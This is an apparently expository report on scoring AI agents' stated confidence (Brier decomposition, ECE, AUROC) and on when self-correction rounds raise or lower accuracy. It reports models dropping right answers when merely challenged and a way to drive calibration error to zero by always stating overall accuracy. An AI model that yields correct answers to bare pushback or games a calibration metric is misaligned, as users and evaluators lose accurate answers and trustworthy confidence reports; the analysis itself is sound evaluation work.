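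GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 1,900 and 1,700 points more than they would have by always stating a confidence of 100. That is only possible if they lowered their confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. Their stated confidence therefore carries some information about which answers are right, though the published total doesn't measure this separately.

### Splitting the score into three parts

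Murphy's decomposition, published in 1973, splits the Brier score into one part for calibration, one for discrimination and one for how hard the outcomes were to predict. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra line by line.

Group the tasks by stated confidence. Take a group in which the agent stated x and a share s succeeded. By the same algebra as in the proof, with s in place of p, its average score is (x − s)² + s(1 − s). Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the tasks, and write b for the base rate. The average of s(1 − s) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (s − b)². So

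Brier score = average of (x − s)² − average of (s − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term, reliability, is a penalty despite its name, and it is zero when every stated confidence matches the success rate of its group. The second term, resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the base rate. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate.

In the log, stated confidence is 0.30 too high in both groups, so reliability is 0.30² = 0.090. The success rates are 0.60 and 0.30, and the base rate is 0.48, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216. Uncertainty is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.090 − 0.0216 + 0.2496 = 0.318.

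Recalibration can remove the first term. If a lookup table replaces 90% with 60% and 60% with 30%, the score falls to 0.228. Lowering the score further requires different information from the agent, because the table assigns the same confidence to all 60 higher-rated tasks, including those that will fail.

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if each group holds a single stated value. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that sorting forecasts into wider bins, as analysts often do, adds two more terms, the variance of the forecasts within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes. Suppose the team puts both values in the log into one bin from 50% to 100%. Reliability is still 0.090, but resolution drops to zero because there is only one group. The three terms now add up to 0.3396. To recover the true score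 of 0.318, the team must add the variance within the bin (0.0216) and subtract twice the covariance (0.0432). In the paper's example of 4,928 sea surface temperature forecasts, the three-part sum exceeded the true score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

Very fine grouping causes a different problem. If an agent states a different number on every task, each group contains one task, and its success rate is 0 or 1. The decomposition is still exact, but resolution equals its maximum and reliability equals the whole Brier score, even if the numbers are random. Both terms can also be misleading when an agent uses thirty different percentages on 100 tasks, because the groups average only about three tasks each.

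Resolution also doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of a forecaster that is always certain and always wrong. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution, but its reliability penalty is 1. If the agent in the log had swapped its numbers, stating 60% on the better group and 90% on the worse one, resolution would still be 0.0216, but reliability would rise to 0.144 and the Brier score to 0.372.

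### Comparing with the base rate

An agent that ignored the tasks and stated 48% every time would get a Brier score of 0.2496, which is better than the logged agent's 0.318. Anyone who used the logged agent's numbers as probabilities would have done better to replace them all with 48%.

The Brier skill score expresses this comparison as one number:

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score from always stating the base rate).

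The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for the constant forecast, and negative for anything worse than the constant forecast. The logged agent scores −0.27, which rises to 0.087 after recalibration. Skill equals (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty, so it is positive only if resolution, which measures how well the agent's confidence separates tasks with different success rates, is larger than reliability, which measures its miscalibration.

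This baseline has a small advantage, because nobody knows the base rate until the tasks are finished. Brier noticed this in 1950 and suggested using the best estimate from past records. If the team's earlier tasks had succeeded 60% of the time, a constant 60% would score 0.264 on this log, which is still better than the agent's score. It's worth reporting which base rate the skill score uses.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, reports the skill score but also assigns fixed labels to raw Brier scores, such as "good calibration" for 0.20. These labels don't transfer to other sets of tasks. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, a constant forecast of 90% scores 0.09, and 0.20 is more than twice that.

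### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. Both gaps in the log are 0.30, so the ECE is 0.30. This is easier to explain than a Brier score because it means that the agent's stated confidence differs from its success rate by 30 percentage points on average.

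The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the agent had stated 52% on the group that succeeds 60% of the time and 42% on the group that succeeds 30% of the time. With ten equal bins, the two values fall into different bins, the gaps are 0.08 and 0.12, and the ECE is 0.096. With five equal bins, both fall in the 40–60% bin, where the agent's underconfidence on the first group cancels its overconfidence on the second. The mean stated confidence is 48%, the same as the base rate, so the ECE is zero.

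*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can push its expected calibration error (ECE) towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This works because ECE ignores discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

This happens with real agents too. Lin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and asked it after each step how likely the whole task was to succeed. Its ECE was 0.65. They then fitted a rule that adjusts the stated numbers without reversing their order, and the ECE fell below 0.001. But the original numbers ranked successes below failures more often than not, and a rule that preserves the order can't fix that. Instead, the rule mapped nearly everything to about 11%, the success rate over all steps. The resulting Brier score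 was 0.098, exactly what a constant forecast of 11% would get, yet a leaderboard sorted by ECE would have put this forecast first.

### AUROC and correlation

AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The log has 48 successes and 52 failures, which makes 2,496 pairs. In 1,008 of them, the success had 90% confidence and the failure had 60%. The reverse was true in 288, and the remaining 1,200 are ties. The AUROC is (1,008 + 600) ÷ 2,496 = 0.644.

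For example, a reviewer might have time to read only 40 of the 100 results. She would find 28 of the 52 failures by reading the ones with 60% confidence, compared with the 21 or so she would expect to find by reading 40 at random.

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences. If the agent stated 9% and 6% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.644. AUROC therefore does not measure overconfidence.

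A value above 0.5 can also come from a small share of the answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found values from 0.527 to 0.683 in small models that stated the maximum confidence almost every time. The ranking came entirely from the 3% to 13% of answers on which they stated lower confidence. If 97% of answers have the same stated confidence, a reviewer can't use it to decide which of those answers to check.

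In the log, the Pearson correlation between stated confidence and the outcome label is 0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Adding a constant to every stated confidence, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation, so it is still 0.29 after the lookup table lowers both stated confidences by 30 points. If the agent states more than two different values, a recalibration that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can change the correlation. AUROC stays the same if the recalibration keeps the values in the same order and creates no new ties. The correlation is undefined if the agent always states the same number.

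How correlation fits into the Brier score is clearest in a second decomposition, due to Yates, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) recommends as easier to understand than Murphy's:

The Brier score equals b(1 − b) + variance of the stated confidences + (mean confidence − b)² − 2 × covariance of confidence and outcome, where b is the mean outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0.

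For the log this is 0.2496 + 0.0216 + 0.090 − 0.0432 = 0.318. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it affects only the last term and not the third, which the 30-point overconfidence produces. The best Brier score possible by shifting and stretching the stated numbers is b(1 − b) × (1 − correlation²), which here is 0.228. The squared correlation, 0.087, is therefore the skill score that this simple recalibration could achieve.

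The table applies all the measures to the same 100 outcomes, changing only what the agent states.

| Stated on the 60 tasks / on the 40 tasks | Points rule | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUROC | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% / 60% (the log) | 120 | 0.318 | −0.27 | 0.30 | 0.644 | 0.29 |
| 60% / 30% (recalibrated) | 240 | 0.228 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.644 | 0.29 |
| 48% / 48% (base rate) | −192 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined |
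| 100% / 0% (exaggerated) | 1,200 | 0.360 | −0.44 | 0.36 | 0.644 | 0.29 |
| 60% / 90% (swapped) | −720 | 0.372 | −0.49 | 0.24 | 0.356 | −0.29 |

ECE can't distinguish the recalibrated numbers from the constant, and it gives the swapped numbers a better score than the original ones. AUROC and correlation can't distinguish the original, recalibrated and exaggerated numbers. The Brier score is best for the recalibrated numbers, but alone it doesn't show why the others score worse. I would want at least a Brier score with its decomposition, an AUROC and the base rate before believing any claim about an agent's confidence.

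### When the agent gets better at the work

The uncertainty term b(1 − b) complicates any comparison of Brier scores over time because it changes with the success rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the tasks succeed, and it shrinks as the success rate moves away from one half. An agent that always states its base rate scores 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90% accuracy, even though its stated confidence in both cases gives no information about which tasks it will fail.

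Overconfident agents benefit even more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the case of a model that always states the same confidence q and has accuracy a. Its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q), and its ECE is the distance between q and a. For an agent that always says 90%:

| Success rate | Brier score, always stating the base rate | Brier score, always stating 90% | ECE, always stating 90% |
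| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

From the first row to the last, this agent's skill score also rises, from −0.64 to 0, while its AUROC stays at 0.5.

The same effect makes comparisons between different sets of tasks unreliable. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster that knew each one exactly typically had a Brier score of 0.167. In another, outcomes were easier to predict, and a forecaster that was 10 percentage points too high on every case typically had a better score, 0.064. An agent that fails every task and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of zero.

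To check whether this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues compared smaller models with larger ones, and reasoning modes with non-reasoning modes, on five question sets. The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (a correlation of −0.67 across 40 comparisons). When they compared the models in ways that hold accuracy fixed, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse.

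One of their methods keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another keeps all the questions but reweights one model's successes and failures until its accuracy matches the other's. The second method is easy to apply to the same agent before and after a correction cycle. If the agent that always says 90% goes from 50% to 80% success, its Brier score falls from 0.41 to 0.17. Reweighting the later results to 50% success brings the score back to 0.41, so the whole improvement came from the agent succeeding more often.

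I don't think this reweighting should replace the ordinary scores, though. Consider an agent that succeeds half the time and states 50% confidence, then improves to 80% success and states 80%. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but reweighting to 50% success makes the later agent appear 30 points overconfident, which penalizes it for accurately reporting its progress. Reweighting only tests whether the agent's confidence on successes and on failures has changed. A team can check that more directly by reporting the average confidence for each group, which in the 100-task log is 82.5% on successes and 73.8% on failures. If neither average has changed after a correction cycle but the Brier score has improved, the improvement came from the success rate.

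### When the log has many steps per task

Some studies collect confidence at every step, label each step with the outcome of its trajectory, and score all the steps together. The resulting AUROC is hard to interpret because it doesn't isolate how well the agent predicts the outcome of a particular attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* explains that a step from a successful run can get higher confidence than a step from a failed run because the attempt is going well, but also because the task is easy or the run is nearly over.

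Differences in difficulty between questions can produce a high AUROC even when the score can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, but only one answer to the hard question is. The model gives every answer to the easy question a score of 1 and every answer to the hard question a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, where all the answers have the same score and it can't help pick out a right one.

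Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within tasks + (1 − λ) × AUROC between tasks,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both come from the same task. In the example there are 100 pairs, of which 18 are within a question. Those 18 are all ties. Of the other 82, the model ranks 81 correctly, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81 ÷ 82) = 0.9.

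If the agent attempts each task only once, no pair comes from the same task, so λ is zero and the AUROC reflects only how the agent ranks different tasks. This applies to the 0.644 in the 100-task log and to the AUROCs from Kaddour and colleagues' 100 coding tasks. These AUROCs can't show whether an agent reviewing its finished patch noticed something about the patch or only recognised a hard task. To find out, the team has to run the same tasks several times.

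Bulut shows how large the difference can be, using signals from inside reasoning models rather than stated confidence. He closely reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849 after four tokens, but its AUROC was 0.496 when he compared only attempts at the same problem.

#### Position in the run

A step's position in an attempt can also distort the AUROC, even when comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at one task. One succeeds after 5 steps, and the other fails when it reaches a limit of 50. In both, the agent states 99% confidence at the first step and one point less at each later step. The stated confidence is identical at every step that both attempts reach, so the confidence at a given step doesn't indicate which attempt will succeed. But the AUROC over all the steps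 is 0.95, because the failed attempt has 45 later steps with lower confidence.

Real agents show the same pattern, because failing runs tend to use up the step budget. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, the agent averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of task, compared with 46 steps and 14% on the hardest. A simple model given only the step number predicted final success with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's stated confidence.

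The remedy is to compare only steps with the same number in attempts at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* calls this depth-matched AUROC and reports it next to the others for two Qwen2.5 agents on 128 ALFWorld tasks, before any training on confidence:

| AUROC over all steps | What it compares | 7B agent | 14B agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | 0.740 | 0.698 |
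| Step number alone | The same pairs, always ranking the earlier step higher | 0.817 | 0.755 |
| Between-task | Each task's average confidence | 0.884 | 0.741 |
| Within-task | Steps from attempts at the same task | 0.651 | 0.653 |
| Depth-matched | The same step number in attempts at the same task | 0.633 | 0.616 |

The pooled value of 0.740 overstates how well the smaller agent monitors its own progress. Counting steps would do better, and most of the agent's ability lies in telling easy tasks from hard ones. Both agents still show some foresight when depth is matched, with 95% intervals above 0.5 (0.57 to 0.72 for the smaller agent, 0.57 to 0.67 for the larger), but it is much weaker than the pooled value suggests. The 14B agent shows no clear foresight over its first three steps, where its within-task value is 0.456 and the interval includes 0.5.

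Pooling steps also distorts the calibration measures, because long failed runs contribute more steps than short successful ones. The 7B agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Its mean stated confidence was about 48% throughout, so its measured overconfidence was 28 points over the first three steps and 42 points over all steps. A constant forecast at the base rate would have a Brier score of 0.16 over attempts and 0.05 over steps. Scoring one confidence per attempt avoids this distortion, provided it is taken at a point fixed in advance, such as the tenth step or the moment before the tests run.

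Which AUROC to use depends on the decision. A team choosing which tasks to give the agent needs between-task ranking, and an agent that only recognises hard tasks is useful for this. A team deciding whether to stop a run under way, or which of five attempts to keep, needs the within-task or depth-matched AUROC. These take more data to measure because they use only tasks that have both a success and a failure, which left 20 of 128 tasks in the 7B agent's early steps.

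## Whether another round of correction improves the answer

Another round of correction can fix wrong answers, but it can also make right answers wrong. Whether accuracy rises depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were right to begin with.

### Repair rate and spoil rate

Suppose a share a of an agent's answers is right before the round. Call the share of wrong answers that the round puts right the repair rate, r, and the share of right answers that it makes wrong the spoil rate, s. Accuracy after the round is

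a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r,

so the change is (1 − a)r − as. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that this equation is exact for any set of tasks graded by the same rule before and after the round. Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)r is larger than as, which is the same as

r ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a).

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), propose running another round only if the share of wrong answers it repairs, divided by the share of right answers it spoils, exceeds the current ratio of right to wrong answers. This threshold rises quickly with accuracy, from 1.5 at 60% to 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

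A round of correction might repair 15% of wrong answers and spoil 5% of right ones, a ratio of 3. An agent that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 would keep 76 and repair 3 of the 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy would fall to 79%. An agent that starts with 60 would keep 57 and repair 6 of the 40 wrong ones, so its accuracy would rise to 63%.

If the rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches the level at which repairs and spoiled answers balance. This level is r ÷ (r + s), here 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 75%. Each round multiplies the distance from 75% by 1 − r − s, or 0.8, so after five rounds the two agents are at about 77% and 70%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. The long-run accuracy is also the break-even point, since a round helps an agent below it and harms one above it.

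These rates describe a procedure on a set of tasks, and the same model can have very different rates in another procedure. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another model, which then solved the same 500 arithmetic problems again. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 answers and spoiled 114. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral repaired 263 and spoiled 10. Extra material can also harm work that was already sound. When Reitich asked Llama to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When he added material from Mistral to the same request, it broke 100.

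### What unaided revision does

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. GPT-4 correctly answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. After it reviewed its answers without outside feedback, 183 were correct. When the experimenters used the known answers to let it revise only its mistakes, 195 were correct.

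Reitich shows that these totals don't determine how many mistakes GPT-4 repaired in the unaided round. It may have spoiled 8 correct answers and repaired none of its 9 mistakes, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9. In the version that used the known answers, it could not spoil any correct answers, so it must have repaired exactly 4 mistakes. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that correction works with reliable outside feedback, but found no successful case of models correcting themselves in general tasks through prompting alone.

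Results from 2026 are more mixed. Liu and Meng tested repeated revision on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of reasoning questions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for o4-mini, and fell for the other models, including GPT-5. Accuracy held or rose in the models with a spoil rate below 0.5% and fell in the rest.

Liu and Meng also tried a "verify-first" prompt, which tells the model to check its existing answer before rewriting it. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's spoil rate fell from 2% to 0%, and correction raised accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. A single round that spoils 2% of right answers can lower accuracy by at most two points, so the original loss probably built up over several rounds. The small gain also shows that the model repaired almost no wrong answers, even when it spoiled no right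 ones. Liu and Meng suspect that raising the repair rate takes training rather than prompting.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested one round of unaided revision with 29 open-weight models. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 comparisons on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference). Some gains were large, however, including more than 25 points for one model on GSM8K.

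Stav and colleagues found more consistent gains. Averaged over five models, revision improved results on every benchmark they used. It helped most on a logic task, where it removed about two thirds of the errors. In this task, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula is true, and checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, revision also tended to help more when answers were easier to check.

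The table combines counts from both studies with the break-even formula.

| Model and task | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
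| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. But the larger model lost accuracy while the smaller one gained 25 points, because the larger one started with many more right answers. Claude Haiku lost accuracy on the multiple-choice questions because it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, not just because it started with many right answers.

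Better models may gain less from another round of correction because they have fewer errors to fix, and those errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected its own errors 1.6 times as often as stronger models did. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that reasoning models gain little from added correction methods.

A better checking procedure can raise the break-even point. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a method in which models use tools to check mathematical answers. Over 1,190 answers from seven models, the method repaired 18.4% of the wrong ones and spoiled 2.8% of the right ones, for a break-even accuracy of 87%. An earlier method, ProgCo, repaired 9.4% and spoiled 3.7%, so it would spoil more answers than it repaired once initial accuracy exceeded 72%.

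How the model is asked to correct its answer also matters. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. When the model criticised its answer and then rewrote it, its accuracy fell from 39% to 26%. When it first restated the puzzle as a set of variables and constraints, accuracy rose to 88%. Stronger models gained much less. For o3-mini, the average over five sets of tasks rose from 73% to 78%, and two of those sets are so small that a single problem moves the score by more than three points.

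### Challenging a right answer

A request to reconsider can suggest that the answer is wrong. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ and found that all of them lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that urged the model more strongly to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

Saadat and Nemzer tested this effect more directly. After the model answered each of their 200 questions, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", with no reason or hint. They tried both replies on the same first answer, in separate conversations, whether or not that answer was right.

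| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers dropped / wrong ones fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers dropped / wrong ones fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 dropped 54% of its right answers after the question but only 23% after the flat contradiction. Claude dropped 7% after the question and 71% after the contradiction. A test that used only one of these replies would have made one of the models look steady. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

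Llama's result shows why a net gain is weak evidence that a model can recognise its mistakes. After the prompt "You are wrong!", Llama abandoned 19% of its right answers and corrected 14% of its wrong ones. It still ended with four more right answers because it started with 127 wrong answers and only 73 right ones.

A team that challenges only the answers it knows to be wrong can't measure the spoil rate, which is how often a challenge turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a correction loop sends comments after every answer, the team needs to test it on right answers too.

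### Repairs that only fix the format

Software usually has to find an answer in the model's text before grading it. If the first reply hits its length limit before stating a final answer, the software marks it wrong. If the revision then states the correct answer in the expected form, the software counts this as a correction, even though the model's answer may not have changed. The software can also make the opposite error, recording that a revision made a correct answer wrong when the revision was only cut off.

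Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much this matters by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = net change where both answers were readable + gains where only the revision was readable − losses where only the first answer was readable.

Revision appeared to raise Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 14.5 points. However, the grader had been unable to read about a fifth of the first answers, and only 0.8 points of the gain came from questions where it could read both the first and revised answers.

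Changing the prompts could reverse the apparent effect. With prompts that often led to cut-off replies, revision lowered the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU by 5.3 points. With improved prompts, revision raised it by 8.0 points. Among the readable pairs, however, the improved prompts changed the effect from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.3, so the whole apparent improvement came from formatting.

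Even when the first answer was unreadable, the correction round may have really changed the model's answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the model's reasoning fixed and forced it to finish with a valid answer. Where at least 8% of the first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain on readable pairs. For the 9B model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above the 0.8 points on readable pairs. Formatting therefore explains most of the apparent gain, but perhaps not all of it.

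The 4B and 9B models made real gains of one to five points on short factual questions from TriviaQA, but the smallest models often spoiled readable right answers. Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, and found no net change among readable pairs despite apparent gains of up to 27.5 points. The evidence for these larger models is weaker because four of the five comparisons had too many unreadable answers to meet the study's standard.

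Other results may have the same problem. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to 0% under a method that checks answers against a list of questions, probably because the model stopped replying in the expected form. In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 650 of 1,319 first responses reached the limit on reasoning length, so the 27 wrong answers it fixed and the 31 right answers it spoiled partly reflect where the text was cut. A log should record the number of unreadable answers in each round, because an average over all rounds would hide changes between them.

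### When to stop

The long-run formula assumes that every round has the same repair and spoil rates, but improvement often slows in real loops. *BiVerify* (2026), which describes a method for checking mathematical solutions forwards and backwards, reports that accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.7%. The first two checks produced 84.6% of the gain. Of 288 wrong answers that became right at some point, 27 ended up wrong again.

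*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports a similar pattern for GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ten attempts to repair each program. The first attempt accounted for 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. Constant rates can produce such fast early progress if they are high. However, between 38% and 49% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program ten times. The repair rate for those runs was effectively zero, so an average over all runs would overstate how much another attempt could help them.

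The spoil rate can also change. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that models become worse at recognising right answers that remain in the loop. A team should therefore measure both rates in each round and stop before the first round whose ratio falls below the threshold.

In real use, nobody knows which answers are right, so the loop must rely on a checker that makes mistakes. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, add two error rates to the model: how often the checker accepts a wrong answer and how often it rejects a right one. They use the checker's verdicts to estimate the probability b that the current answer is right. With repair rate r and spoil rate s, the expected gain from another repair is (1 − b)r − bs, so the agent should repair only if b is below r ÷ (r + s). If r is 15% and s is 5%, it should stop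 once b reaches 75%.

Suppose 80% of answers are right before checking, and a good checker rejects 10% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it rejects 8 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so a rejected answer has a 33% chance of being right and is worth repairing. If the same repair rates apply to rejected answers, repairing only those raises accuracy to 82%, whereas repairing every answer lowers it to 79%.

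If an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, a poor checker that rejects 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones will reject 32 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A rejected answer still has a 76% chance of being right, so the agent should keep it.

Wu and colleagues warn that the checker's acceptance rate can rise while true accuracy falls. This can happen if repairs make wrong answers more convincing. Suppose the good checker still accepts 90% of right answers, but now accepts 50% of wrong ones instead of 20%. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the acceptance rate rises from 76% to 80%, so a team that watched only the acceptance rate would keep the loop running.

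In a difficult test on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues' rule was 60.6 points more accurate than five fixed rounds of repair, and it used 0.72 rounds on average. Much of that advantage may come from repairing less, since some of the repairers they measured damaged close to 94% of valid answers. The rule also needs estimates of how often repair fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones, which they obtained from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers. These estimates become unreliable if the checker barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In that case, their fallback replaces an answer only when the checker rates the new one clearly better.

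Another approach is to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. Zhang trained classifiers to make this decision using the model's confidence and other features of the first response. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while selective revision raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but selective revision left it at 56%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every classifier was tested on separate data. Liu and Meng found that a method that stops early based on confidence prevented harmful revision but scored 3.8 points lower, which they attribute to asking for the confidence.

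### Recovery during an agent's run

Agents also correct mistakes during a task, without a separate review, because they can see the effects of their actions. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop applications. In one run, an agent typed its departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later, and went back to the airline's site.

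Two language models proposed labels for the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. The difference was about as large on tasks where both models made errors.

Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. The groups differ in ways other than recovery, so these figures don't show that partial recovery is useless. A run can show partial recovery only if it contains at least two errors, so this group probably includes harder tasks. An easy task also makes both recovery and completion more likely. Some unrecovered errors caused the task to fail, so part of the relationship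 is true almost by definition.

Duan and colleagues then paired each error that the agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, but from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type and 47.5% when it was of a different type. When agents recovered from the later error in a same-type pair, that recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases.

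Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. This is possible, since the earlier steps may still be in the agent's context. But every pair begins with a successful recovery, so there is no comparison with errors that followed a failed one. Some types of error are also easier to fix than others. If agents usually recover from typing in the wrong field, they will tend to recover both times, even if they learn nothing in between. Runs with many errors also contribute many pairs, so a few unusual runs can strongly affect the percentages.

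Each same-type pair also shows that recovering from an error did not prevent the agent from making another of the same kind. To test whether the first recovery helped with the second, researchers could copy a run just before the later error, remove the record of the earlier recovery from one copy, and compare how often the two copies recover.

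## How confidence changes over steps and rounds

A round of revision can make an agent more confident in its answer without improving the answer. If its confidence rises from 80% to 90% while its success rate falls from 60% to 55%, its overconfidence grows from 20 to 35 percentage points.

### Repeated revision of an answer

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked calibration over repeated rounds of self-improvement in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The models answered questions from all 57 subjects in MMLU, wrote feedback on their own answers, and revised them. In some versions the models first reasoned for up to 128 or 512 tokens, and in others the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of self-correction. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of the output tokens, and the models never stated it themselves.

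ECE rose over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were right less often in the fifth round than in the first. With plain prompting, Llama's ECE stayed below about 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. Overconfidence can produce an ECE of 0.7 only if at most 30% of answers are right, and guessing among MMLU's four options gets 25%. If the models' ECE came close to 0.7, they could barely do the task, and stronger models might behave differently.

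Huang and colleagues also combined revision with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a fitted number before converting them to probabilities. They compared calibrating only before the revisions, only after them, and after every round. In their abstract they recommend calibrating after every round, but in their results ECE was lowest when they calibrated once at the end. For Llama, the other two schedules gave a higher ECE than revision without calibration.

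Calibrating first probably worked badly because later revisions change the probabilities that the correction was fitted to. The poor result for calibrating after every round is harder to explain, since that method still ends with a calibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions between calibrations weaken their effect.

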